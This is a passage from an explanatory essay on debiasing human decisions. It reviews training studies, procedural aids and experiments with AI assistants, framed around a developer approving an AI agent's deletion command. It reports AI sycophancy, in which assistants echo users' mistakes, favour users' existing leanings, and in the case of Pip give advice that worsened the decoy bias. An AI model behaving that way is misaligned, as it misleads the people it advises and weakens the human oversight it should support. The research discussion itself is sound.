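*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) is the best-known evidence that a short course can transfer, and the only study in Korteling and colleagues' review that adequately tested transfer. HEC Paris, a business school, offered its graduate students a free session that it said could improve their "managerial decision-making ability". In the session, students played *Missing*, the game about the vanished neighbour, for 80 to 100 minutes. All but 2 of the 318 students signed up.

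The students also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary courses. It was not on the syllabus, different staff ran it, and nobody connected it with the game. In the case, each student led a motor-racing team and had to choose between racing, which risked an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing, which had a large but certain cost. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launching in cold weather in 1986.

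The evidence is in two graphs. One plots past engine failures against temperature and shows no clear pattern. The other plots the races without a failure, on a different vertical scale. Students have to combine the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail at today's low temperature. A student who already wants to race because the payoffs look good can check the first graph, find nothing alarming and stop there.

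Sellier and colleagues left out 26 students who weren't sure that the case was new to them. Among the remaining 290, 72.2% of the untrained students and 58.8% of the trained students chose to race.

The current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports that trained students were 19% less likely to make the worse choice, which was to race. The original abstract gave 29%, but 19% matches the data because 72.2% of untrained students chose to race and the rate among trained students was 13.4 points lower, a relative reduction of 18.6%. Most trained students still chose to race (about 59 in 100, compared with about 72 in 100 without training), so the net change was about 13 students in 100, and the 19% shouldn't be read as the share of students who showed transfer.

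#### Who got the training first

Sellier and colleagues did not assign students to the two groups at random. Students picked a session from a 20-day schedule. Those who played the training game before the case formed the trained group, and those who played afterwards formed the untrained group, along with 22 who never turned up. Better decision-makers might have booked earlier sessions. The trained students did score higher on a three-question test of whether people reflect before giving an intuitive answer (2.44 against 2.18), though the training game could have caused that.

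Two checks make selection a less likely explanation. The effect hardly changed when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for the reflection test, grades, gender, work experience and English. They also compared students who had played just before the case with students who played just after it, because students with appointments close together should differ little. Among those who played within three days of the case, 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the untrained students chose to race. Within one day, it was 50.0% and 85.7%. But the one-day comparison included only 50 students, and the published statistics imply that only 14 of them were untrained.

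#### Better judgment or more caution?

The right answer in this case was also the cautious one, so the result can't show whether the game made students better at recognising a dangerous race or just more reluctant to take risks. A second case in which the team ought to race would have shown which, by measuring how often students wrongly chose not to race.

Sellier and colleagues tried to rule out caution as an explanation by adjusting for how confident students were in their decision. The training effect remained barely significant (p = 0.047). But confidence is a poor measure of caution, because a cautious person can be very sure about withdrawing.

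The students' written reasons don't resolve the question either. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the deciding fact in the case. Sellier and colleagues take this as a sign that both groups read the case equally carefully. But if the game had taught students to look for evidence against racing, more of them would probably have found it.

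#### After six or seven weeks

Sellier and colleagues also report that the effect did not fade. They found no significant difference between trained students who had played up to 11 days before the case and those who had played 43 to 52 days before. Comparing the trained students with those who had no training is more informative. The gaps and intervals below are calculated from the published percentages.

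| Group | Chose to race | Gap from untrained | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78 of 108 (72.2%) | | |
| Trained up to 11 days before | 71 of 125 (56.8%) | 15.4 points | 3.3 to 27.5 |
| Trained 43 to 52 days before | 36 of 57 (63.2%) | 9.1 points | −6.0 to 24.2 |

The group with the long delay did somewhat better than the untrained students, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.23). The data are compatible with the effect having lasted in full or having disappeared. A study would need roughly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points.

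This comparison also mixes the effect of the training with any differences between the classes, in teaching or in the students themselves. The game sessions ran for only 20 days, so by the time a class met six weeks after its students had played, nobody in it could still be waiting for a session. At least 86 of the 108 untrained students must therefore have come from other classes.

An hour and a half of training probably changed one unprompted decision within the next week or two, which is more than most debiasing research has shown. But the participants were students making a decision about an imaginary race.

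### Test scores and decisions among professionals

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained contributors to a European country's national risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and impact of disasters such as floods and terrorist attacks. Of the 71 contributors they recruited, 56 completed both questionnaires, and these 56 made up more than half of all such analysts in the country. The researchers also trained master's students, 116 of whom finished.

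The training took about 40 minutes. All participants heard a 15-minute scripted lecture on cognitive biases and then worked in groups through the racing case that Sellier and colleagues had used as their test. Before and after the training, they answered questions about how they would test a rule or find the cause of an outcome. Some questions were about national risks and others were about unrelated subjects.

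Confirmation bias fell in both groups and on both kinds of question. Analysts were less biased than students from the start, even outside their own field, which the researchers had not expected. But after training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions.

Only test scores improved in this study, and participants answered the second questionnaire straight after the training, in the same room. The study had no untrained group, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice with the questions. Half the participants got the two sets of questions in reverse order, which rules out an easier second set.

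Heerma van Voss and colleagues did not measure whether the analysts' forecasts improved. Doing so would have been hard, because they ran the training at the conference that marked the publication of the assessment, and such assessments appear once every five years. They nevertheless conclude that training offers "considerable benefits" to national risk analysis, citing Sellier and colleagues for the claim that it carries over to the field, although one coursework decision is weak evidence for that claim.

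#### Clinicians

Researchers have tested debiasing on medical decisions more often, but mostly on paper. *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) covers 17 studies with 1,530 participants. More than half were medical students, and only 30 were attending physicians, the senior doctors with final responsibility for patients. Eight studies reported better diagnostic accuracy from at least one intervention, five found no improvement, and four measured or reported something else, such as knowledge of biases.

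Those eight results concern decisions, since participants had to name a diagnosis and could be wrong, but they worked from written case descriptions. None of the studies examined diagnosis in a clinic or had a long-term follow-up. A written case also leaves less for the doctor to notice, because the writer has already picked out the symptoms worth mentioning and presented them as a problem to solve.

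In one study in the review, Mamede and colleagues taught doctors which features distinguish diseases that look alike, instead of focusing on biases, and this approach seems promising. Tung and Melchiorre suggest that teaching people medicine may do more to prevent biased diagnoses than teaching them how to reason. If so, the equivalent for a developer would be learning more about where backups are usually stored.

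#### Social workers

There is very little evidence on social workers. Featherston, Shlonsky and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making*, searched ten databases and found four relevant studies, three on mental-health diagnoses and one on whether to return children to their families. An online training course and a charting tool reportedly reduced errors.

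A social work study of consider-the-opposite, in which people ask why their first judgment might be wrong, found no effect on decisions. If the researchers prompted people to use the method, the result can't be explained by people failing to notice that it applied. The method helps only if people can come up with a good answer, and they may not be able to when a family's history is ambiguous. Fasolo and colleagues cite an experiment by Nagtegaal and colleagues in which the method did correct anchoring in ratings of employees' performance. A single null result doesn't show that the method is useless in social work, but there is no good evidence that it works there.

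#### Judgments about race, gender and age

The broadest recent review, *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (Merla, Gabbert and Scott, 2025), covers 38 studies on implicit bias, the unintended influence of stereotypes about characteristics such as race, gender and age. It excludes studies of anchoring and confirmation bias, so its results apply more directly to someone who approves parole or job applications than to someone who approves code. It includes only studies that measured a judgment with real or simulated consequences for another person, rather than just a change in attitude.

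Bias training has had mixed results. In jury studies, instructions and videos about implicit bias led jurors to discuss bias more, but did not reduce disparities in verdicts and sometimes made jurors overcorrect. Two training formats improved ratings of Arab and Moroccan job applicants, but the improvement faded within three months.

Police training did much better. In a study by James and colleagues, officers spent about 12 hours learning about bias and practising encounters in realistic simulators, with immediate feedback. Their conduct in real encounters improved, particularly towards poorer people, and complaints of discrimination fell over ten months of monitoring. This is the best evidence in the review that training can change professional work. The training may have succeeded because it closely resembled the job, so officers had less need to adapt what they learned.

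Of the 38 studies, only this one and one other found a strong effect on decisions in a real professional setting. The other study gave hospital staff a protocol rather than training them to think differently.

### Changing the procedure instead

Staff don't have to notice when bias might be affecting their decisions if the hospital builds the right step into every patient's care. In a study that Merla and colleagues single out, Hamm and colleagues introduced a standard protocol for managing labour. Caesarean rates fell and newborns' health improved among Black patients, with no harm to other patients. The protocol applied to every patient and required no extra staff time at the bedside.

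Other procedures limit discretion in a similar way. Teachers showed a racial gap in their grading when they graded more freely, but not when they used a detailed rubric. Men who fixed the weight of each hiring criterion before seeing any applications lost their usual preference for one gender, presumably because they could no longer change the job's requirements to suit their favourite candidate.

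Merla and colleagues found strong effects in 14 of the 18 studies that changed the procedure, compared with 7 of the 18 that tried to change the person. The difference appears to strongly favor changing the procedure, though there are three reasons to discount it somewhat.

Half of the 14 come from one article, in which Feng and colleagues changed how lists of job candidates were laid out. Without that article, the counts are 7 of 11 against 7 of 18. Selectors tended to favour candidates listed individually over those shown as a group, so grouping the majority candidates helped minority candidates, and grouping the minority candidates hurt them. The layout uses a second bias to offset the first, in whatever direction the designer chooses, rather than removing it. By Fasolo and colleagues' definition, this kind of intervention requires someone to identify the less biased option beforehand.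 That is feasible for a shortlist that ought to be more balanced, but much harder when nobody yet knows which of an agent's commands is the dangerous one.

The distinction between the two categories is also unclear. Merla and colleagues count an on-screen reminder that age can bias hiring as a way of changing the person, and it worked. But people don't have to remember a reminder that appears as they make the decision, and an employer could make it a permanent part of the form. Only 2 of the 38 studies delivered their intervention well before the decision, so the comparison provides very little evidence about whether people can apply a lesson in later work, which is the main doubt about training.

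Most of these studies used simplified tasks, often with students or online volunteers. Each approach has only one strong result from a real professional setting. Changed procedures have more field evidence in general. In Fasolo and colleagues' review, 22 of the 62 studies of changed procedures took place in the field, compared with 5 of the 32 studies of training, warnings or feedback.

#### Hiding information and doing the arithmetic

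Some procedures hide irrelevant information from decision-makers to keep it from swaying them. The trial of this approach in Merla and colleagues' review was inconclusive. Staff who screened applicants for medical residencies made similar choices whether or not they saw identifying details, but they had shown no bias for the redaction to correct. Hiding information makes most sense where there is evidence that the information distorts judgment and the overseer is unlikely to need it.

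The charting tool from the social work review, a nomogram, tackles the error that Tversky and Kahneman found with their engineers and lawyers: neglect of the base rate, or how common something is to begin with. A diagnostic nomogram has three scales. The clinician marks the base rate on the first and the strength of the test result on the second, lays a ruler across the two marks, and reads the answer from the third. The chart carries out Bayes' rule in the form

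$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the result is among people who have the condition than among people who don't. Suppose that 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder, and that a positive questionnaire is seven times as common among them. The odds go from 5/95, or 0.053, to 0.37, which is a probability of 27%. A clinician who looked only at the positive result might have guessed far higher. With the chart, they don't need to remember that base-rate neglect exists, although they do need a sound figure for the base rate.

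#### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A more structured procedure is not necessarily better. Intelligence agencies have long recommended analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer of the CIA developed partly to counter confirmation bias. It applies consider-the-opposite using a table. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top and every piece of evidence down the side, marks whether each piece fits each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

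*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method and used it to estimate probabilities with analysts from the same cohort who did the task however they liked. The group using the method was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. One possible reason is that the method's table records whether evidence fits a hypothesis, while a good estimate also depends on how much better the evidence fits that hypothesis than the others.

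In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that trained analysts did not follow all the method's steps, and found mixed evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias.

Mandel and colleagues used simple arithmetic to make the estimates more accurate, which the method had not done. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the estimates of different analysts. The average error fell by 61%. The analysts didn't have to learn anything or even know about the adjustments.

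#### Only while in use

None of these aids depends on anyone's memory. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says in a summary of the 38-study review that checks and criteria built into an organisation's forms and software work without relying on individual recall or motivation. For the same reason, the effect should be no weaker two months later, provided the form is still in use and people still fill it in properly.

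That last condition often fails. CREST warns that uneven use weakens such aids and can create new inconsistencies, for instance if one office applies a rubric strictly and another treats it as a formality. An optional checklist also means that people again have to notice when they need it, which they are least likely to do when they feel sure of themselves.

An aid protects people only against problems its designer foresaw. A company could set up its approval tool to list a directory's contents before showing the agent's note, and the developer with the backup would be safer from the first day, without any training. But if the agent instead asked to overwrite the backup with an empty file, a rule that covered only deletions would not apply. And if the developer moved to a team whose tool showed the note first, it could sway them as easily as before.

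## What AI assistants do to bias at the moment of decision

Unlike a fixed form, an AI assistant can respond to a command that nobody planned for. It can point out that overwriting a backup with an empty file destroys the data just as deleting it would. Most people in the tumour experiments missed the connection until they were given a hint, and an assistant can give the hint while the approval prompt is still on the screen. A training course can only advise people to look for contrary evidence, whereas an assistant can ask why a folder of "stale cache files" holds last night's database export. An assistant also doesn't get tired. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but a company can start a fresh copy of a model for every command, so the fiftieth gets the same scrutiny as the first.

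This case is strong, but it assumes the assistant has the facts. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people solve survival ranking problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The users' mistakes carried over into the assistant's replies, which made both its feedback and the final rankings worse. Similarly, a developer who mistakenly tells an assistant "I'm clearing out some cache files" may get a reply that repeats the mistake in more polished wording.

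The benefit also depends on what the assistant does with the facts. It might give an answer, such as advice to refuse the command, but this helps only when the answer is right. It might ask a reflective question, such as what the developer would lose if the agent's note were wrong, but this helps only when the person can answer it. Or it might argue against whatever the developer is about to do, which automates the consider-the-opposite technique. An assistant that does this objects to sound decisions too, so it helps only people who can tell a good objection from a weak one.

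### The Behavioural Insights Team experiment

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, compared answers with reflective questions in August 2025. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports the results for 3,793 adults in the UK and US. They worked through short online problems, some of them with an assistant called Pip, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. BIT assigned people at random to four groups:

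- The control group had no assistant.
- The optional group could click to chat with Pip about each problem.
- The required group had to send Pip at least one message before answering. Pip was free to give its best guess. (BIT calls this group "Shown LLM".)
- The reflective group also had to message Pip, but BIT had instructed it to ask open-ended questions instead of giving solutions.

Each problem had two versions, and each half of a group saw a different one. The gap between the two halves' answers measures the bias. The figures for the optional and reflective groups, and all the figures for the decoy effect, are calculated from BIT's regression table.

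| Gap between the two versions | Control | Optional | Required | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (shift in median estimate) | 24,000 | 9,600 | 2,000 | 19,600 |
| Decoy effect (percentage points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

All four changes in the required group are statistically significant. In the optional group, only the changes in anchoring and the decoy effect are significant, and in the reflective group, none are.

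#### Sunk cost

Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and that the local library then offered them a better room for free. Half had already paid the hotel a nonrefundable $300. The other half had paid a $30 deposit and would owe $270 on the day. In the control group, about 52% of those who had paid in full stayed with the hotel, compared with 23% of those who had paid the deposit. In the required group, the figures were 32% and 16%. Pip advised that the library was the better option whatever people had already spent.

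The two versions differ in future cost as well as sunk cost. Keeping the hotel would cost half the participants nothing more and the other half another $270, so some of the 29-point gap may be a sensible response to that difference. The library was still the better choice in both versions, and the required group chose it more often in both.

The reflective group did not. Its gap shrank a little, but mainly because more of the people who had paid only a deposit chose the hotel (about 30%, up from 23%). People were giving more wrong answers, even though the gap alone would suggest a slight improvement.

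#### Outcome bias

In this problem, a taxi driver has to get a passenger to the airport. A very accurate app reports that 11% of drivers are late by one route and 15% by the other. The driver takes the better route, and the passenger either catches the flight or misses it because of a truck. Participants then chose a route for the next trip. A single delay is very little evidence against the app's figures, but a missed flight raised the share choosing the worse route by 32 percentage points in the control group and by 10 in the required group.

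#### Anchoring

BIT asked people whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below either 100 or 50,000, and told them that a computer had picked the comparison figure at random. People then gave their own estimates. The true number is about 9,900. Seeing 50,000 instead of 100 raised the median estimate by about 24,000 in the control group and about 2,000 in the required group.

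#### The decoy effect

The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. BIT offered an online magazine subscription for $59, or print and online together for $125. Half the participants also saw a decoy, which was print alone for $125. Adding it cut the share choosing the $59 subscription by about 10 points in the control group, and by about 30 in the required group. (The control group didn't show the classic effect at all, since the decoy failed to increase the share choosing the $125 bundle.)

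BIT's testing of Pip suggests a reason. Without the decoy, Pip could describe the $125 price as an "anchor" meant to influence the buyer, which made the bundle seem like a trick and the $59 option seem safer. This misuses the concept, because $125 was simply the price of the bundle. With the decoy, Pip correctly explained that it steers people towards the bundle, but then recommended the bundle as the logical choice on a direct comparison. The bundle looks so good only in comparison with the decoy. The choice should depend on whether a print edition is worth another $66 to this particular reader, and adding a print-only option doesn't change that.

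Pip could name the bias and describe how it works, but still gave advice that made it worse. An assistant's recommendation may therefore reflect a bias even when the assistant can explain that bias fluently.

### The people who gave up

Each of Pip's replies took between one and ten seconds to appear, and the median time to finish was six minutes in the control group and almost ten in the required and reflective groups. In the control group, 94% of people finished, compared with 83% of the optional group, 70% of the required group and 65% of the reflective group. If the people who quit were more prone to bias than those who finished, the required group would look less biased even if Pip had no effect on bias.

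We can work out how much this might matter. The control and required groups each started with 1,301 people, of whom 1,225 and 908 finished. Suppose that everyone who finished with Pip would also have finished without it. Then about 74% of the control finishers (908/1,225) were people who would have stayed if BIT had made them use Pip, and the other 26% would have quit. If both kinds of people were spread evenly across the two versions of a problem, the control group's gap is a weighted average:

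$$g_{\text{control}} = 0.74\,g_{\text{stay}} + 0.26\,g_{\text{quit}}$$

The required group's gap should be compared with g_stay, the gap among people who would have stayed, but nobody can observe g_stay. In the worst case, all would-be quitters keep the hotel after paying in full and none do after paying a deposit, so their gap, g_quit, is 100 points. With a control gap of 29 points, g_stay is then only about 4. The required group's gap was 16, so in this case Pip would have made the sunk-cost effect about four times as large.

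That is far-fetched. For Pip to have had no effect on sunk-cost bias, the would-be quitters' gap would have to be 66 points, about four times that of the people who stayed. For outcome bias, it would have to be 95 points. Differences that large are hard to believe, but smaller ones could still exaggerate the benefit. If the would-be quitters had a sunk-cost gap of 45 points, Pip would really have reduced the gap by about 7 points instead of 13.

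The effects could also shrink or reverse under the worst-case bounds that BIT published. But when BIT analysed everyone who had answered each question, including people who quit later, the sunk-cost gap still fell by a similar amount, from 27 points to 14. Dropout may well have inflated the benefits, but it probably doesn't fully account for them.

### Better reasoning or a borrowed answer?

On the births question, people seem to have taken Pip's answer rather than used Pip to help them think. In BIT's regression, which adjusts for age, income and other characteristics, the required group's median estimate was about 8,800 after the low anchor and 9,700 after the high one. The control group's medians were about 600 and 24,000. Learning to distrust a random number would not have taught people how many babies are born each day, so the required group almost certainly got the figure from Pip.

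An answer from an AI assistant may not help people with the next problem. BIT tested this by taking Pip away and giving everyone two more problems, a decoy problem about gym classes and a sunk-cost problem about going to a badly reviewed film. The groups did not differ significantly on either, even though Pip had helped some of them with the same two biases only minutes earlier.

The film problem is a weak test, though. Half the participants already had a ticket, and the others would have to buy one for $20. Even someone who ignored sunk costs would be more willing to go if they already had a ticket, because going would cost nothing more.

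If Pip's advice had worked by making people think, the reflective version should have worked at least as well, but it did not. The reflective version's only significant effect was on a pair of moral dilemmas about killing one person to save five. People are much more willing to approve of switching a train to another track than of pushing a man off a bridge, and the reflective assistant narrowed this difference by about 14 points. BIT suggests that it made people consider how similar the cases are. That is plausible, but more consistent answers are better only if the two acts are morally equivalent, and many philosophers would say they are not.

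Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025) also found no benefit from adding reflection. In *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, 434 people made decisions before and after a single exchange with ChatGPT. With its standard instructions, ChatGPT significantly reduced the effect of cognitive biases in every scenario, and instructions designed to make people reflect did not strengthen the effect. Everyone used ChatGPT, so some of the improvement may come from deciding a second time, but that can't explain why the reflective instructions had no advantage.

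One possible reason is that the questions were too general. BIT's examples for Pip included "What would a successful outcome look like?", which is not much help to someone estimating births. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that people get better at spotting flawed reasoning when an assistant phrases its explanation as a question. Such a question contains information as well as a reason to think. For example, a developer who is asked "Did you notice that this folder holds last night's export?" learns what is in the folder.

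The best evidence that information matters more than reflection comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. Before some of the decisions, chosen at random, they chatted for about three minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. On problems with a correct answer, an ordinary chat raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small improvement. Across all 30 tasks, it also moved people away from their first leanings, so that those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chat.

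This movement was larger when the assistant stated more facts and, on problems with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. The movement was no larger when people chatted for longer or when the assistant asked more questions. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't vary these features at random, so these are only correlations, but the advice probably didn't work mainly by getting people to reflect.

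But people don't adopt everything an assistant suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants divided money between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. AI advisers suggested a specific amount in 64% of conversations and human advisers in 33%, but neither changed how much people gave. This may be because most people already have some idea of how generous they want to be, whereas very few know the US birth rate. An overseer's decisions usually involve both facts and values, so an assistant may influence whether the developer thinks a folder holds a backup much more than how much risk the developer will accept.

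### Assistants that argue the other side

Even an agreeable assistant raises some points against a person's view. In Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chats, 62% of the considerations the assistant raised supported the person's first leaning and 38% went against it. When they instructed the assistant to help people feel confident in their leaning, the supporting share rose to 77% and people with opposing leanings no longer moved closer together. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that an assistant that favoured people's leanings, as the one in the ordinary chats did, would drive the two sides further apart.

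A designer could also make the assistant disagree on purpose. In *Biased AI improves human decision-making but reduces trust*, Lai, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 2,500 people evaluate information with help from either a neutral or a politically slanted version of GPT-4o. People with a slanted assistant were more accurate and less biased than people with a neutral one, and the benefit was greater when the assistant's views opposed their own. However, participants underestimated how much the slanted assistants helped and overestimated how much the neutral ones did. Giving people two assistants, with slants on either side of their own views, closed this gap between perceived and actual help.

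This is probably because people scrutinise an assistant they disagree with more closely than one that seems neutral. But distrust is harmful when the assistant is right. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot is less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they see it as partisan. To slant an assistant deliberately, the designer must also know which way the person leans, which is easier to tell in party politics than when someone is approving an agent's commands.

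An easier option is to ask the assistant to challenge its own answers. In *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025), the psychologist Thomas Hills followed ChatGPT's answers with that question. When he asked about the claim that too much choice puts people off choosing, ChatGPT explained the effect and the evidence for it. It mentioned the dispute over whether the effect is real only after the follow-up, although a large meta-analysis had put the average effect size at virtually zero. Hills repeated each of his examples more than ten times with similar results.

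But he chose examples in which the first answer was flawed or incomplete, and nobody used the replies to make decisions. We don't know how often the same question would lead ChatGPT to cast doubt on a good answer, and an overseer would need to know that false-alarm rate.

#### Devil's advocates in groups

Committees have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging consensus. The job can be unpleasant, especially for a junior member, and software could do it without risking a career.

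Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had GPT-5 facilitate online groups of three. Each group had to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Every member knew some facts the others didn't, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling its facts. Groups often fail at this because they keep discussing what everybody already knows.

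GPT-5 had three ways to intervene. Whenever someone posted a message, it scored each of them from 0 to 100 for how much it would help:

1. It could summarise the discussion, for example when people were comparing several qualities at once.
2. It could nudge a member who had gone quiet.
3. It could play devil's advocate when people were agreeing quickly without considering alternatives.

GPT-5 wrote that message if the highest score was above 70. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%) without the assistant and in 52 of 92 (57%) with it. Whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference.

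GPT-5 didn't have the candidates' ratings or the correct answer in this experiment, so the members had to work out who was best themselves. This makes the experiment the clearest evidence that an assistant can improve people's own reasoning. When GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members also shared more of the facts that only they knew about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

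Córdova and colleagues didn't test the three interventions separately, so we can't tell how much the devil's advocate contributed. Groups with the assistant were also much more likely to be unanimous, whichever candidate they chose. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members agreed on the best candidate, some of the improvement may come from more agreement rather than better judgment. This is a concern for oversight, because a review board that agrees more readily doesn't necessarily catch more errors.

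Experiments on groups with unequal power have mostly measured how people feel. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. When an AI system posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. Another version also let the junior send objections privately, which the system reworded and posted as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, even though the researchers designed this version to protect them.

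In an earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior participants felt less alone when an AI devil's advocate joined in, but described its effect on the decision as subtle. One said that if the outcome would be the same, it would be better to save the energy and decide without AI. An assistant that makes a junior reviewer more willing to object to a dangerous plan could matter a great deal, but neither experiment shows that groups made more accurate decisions.

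### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody can look up the answer in advance. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people six questions in November 2023, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea the following month. One group could consult a version of GPT-4-Turbo that was told to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record. Another group had the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

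People's errors were 24% smaller than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the deliberately biased one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. A question about Bitcoin strongly affected this comparison, and without it the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one.

Oddly, the biased assistant helped even though it gave a figure nearly six times too high when asked directly about the migrants. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement. Part of the explanation is probably that some people were guessing with no idea of the right order of magnitude. On some questions, before Schoenegger and colleagues trimmed extreme answers, the groups' average errors differed by a factor of up to a thousand. Even a poor estimate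 helps someone who would otherwise be wrong by that much, but it would be far less useful to an expert.

AI has also improved so much since 2023 that beating unaided people is no longer a demanding test for a person working with AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that performed statistically on par with superforecasters on a standard benchmark, and *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) notes that AI has been outperforming humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Complementarity is a harder test because the pair must also beat the AI working alone.

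Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a small pilot of this kind with questions from a prediction market. She scored forecasts by their squared error on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better and always answering "50%" earns 25. People without AI averaged 14.7, and four AI models without people averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the people who had AI by how they used it:

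| How people used the AI | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Checked a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

Only the people who reasoned with the AI did better than the models' average. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than people with no AI, perhaps because they looked for agreement and became more confident when they found it. If so, asking an AI for a second opinion can strengthen confirmation bias. But each of these two groups had only nine people, and Ming classified them by how they chose to use the AI. The nine who reasoned with it scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning tests, so they might have done well with any tool.

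In a separate test, Ming gave 30 people an assistant that asked questions and withheld answers. A somewhat larger share of people reasoned with it (30%, compared with 21%), but those who would otherwise have copied its answers did no better than people working alone. Users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10. These ratings, and the 35% of BIT's reflective group who quit, suggest that many overseers would switch such an assistant off if they could.

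### Professionals and newer models

There is very little evidence on professionals. BIT, Conlon and Schwardmann, Schoenegger and colleagues, and Córdova and colleagues all recruited members of the public online, and nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of whether an AI assistant reduces these biases in professionals at work. Zhou and colleagues observed professional and student developers working on real projects. The developers later undid or discarded 29% of their actions involving AI, a higher rate than for their other actions. But the study had no comparison group working without AI, and undoing a suggestion may just mean that it was easy to try.

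Newer models might avoid a mistake like Pip's advice on magazines, though nobody has repeated BIT's experiment with one. They still tend to side with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including some released in 2026. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

BIT's problems were also easier for an assistant than most oversight decisions, because BIT put the full text of each problem into Pip's instructions. Nobody gives the developer's assistant the full facts in this way. If it sees only the command and the agent's note about cache files, it has no more evidence than the developer that the directory holds a backup. To find the backup, it needs permission to open the directory and then has to open it.

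## Automation bias and why people accept wrong machine advice

If the developer's assistant never opens the directory, it probably won't object to deleting it. The backup then survives only if the developer looks inside anyway, and automation bias makes that less likely. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s while studying aviation. The industry had automated much of the cockpit to reduce human error, and Mosier and Skitka suspected that crews were now relying on the computer's output instead of checking for themselves.

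Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is following wrong machine advice, either without checking it or despite information that contradicts it. The developer makes an omission error by approving the deletion because no warning appeared, and a commission error by approving it because the assistant called the directory safe to delete.

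### Eighty students in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka describes the experiment in more detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention, while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the plane passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the right button.

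Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
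|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 94% | 82% |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 59% | 97% |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 35% | No instruction to follow |

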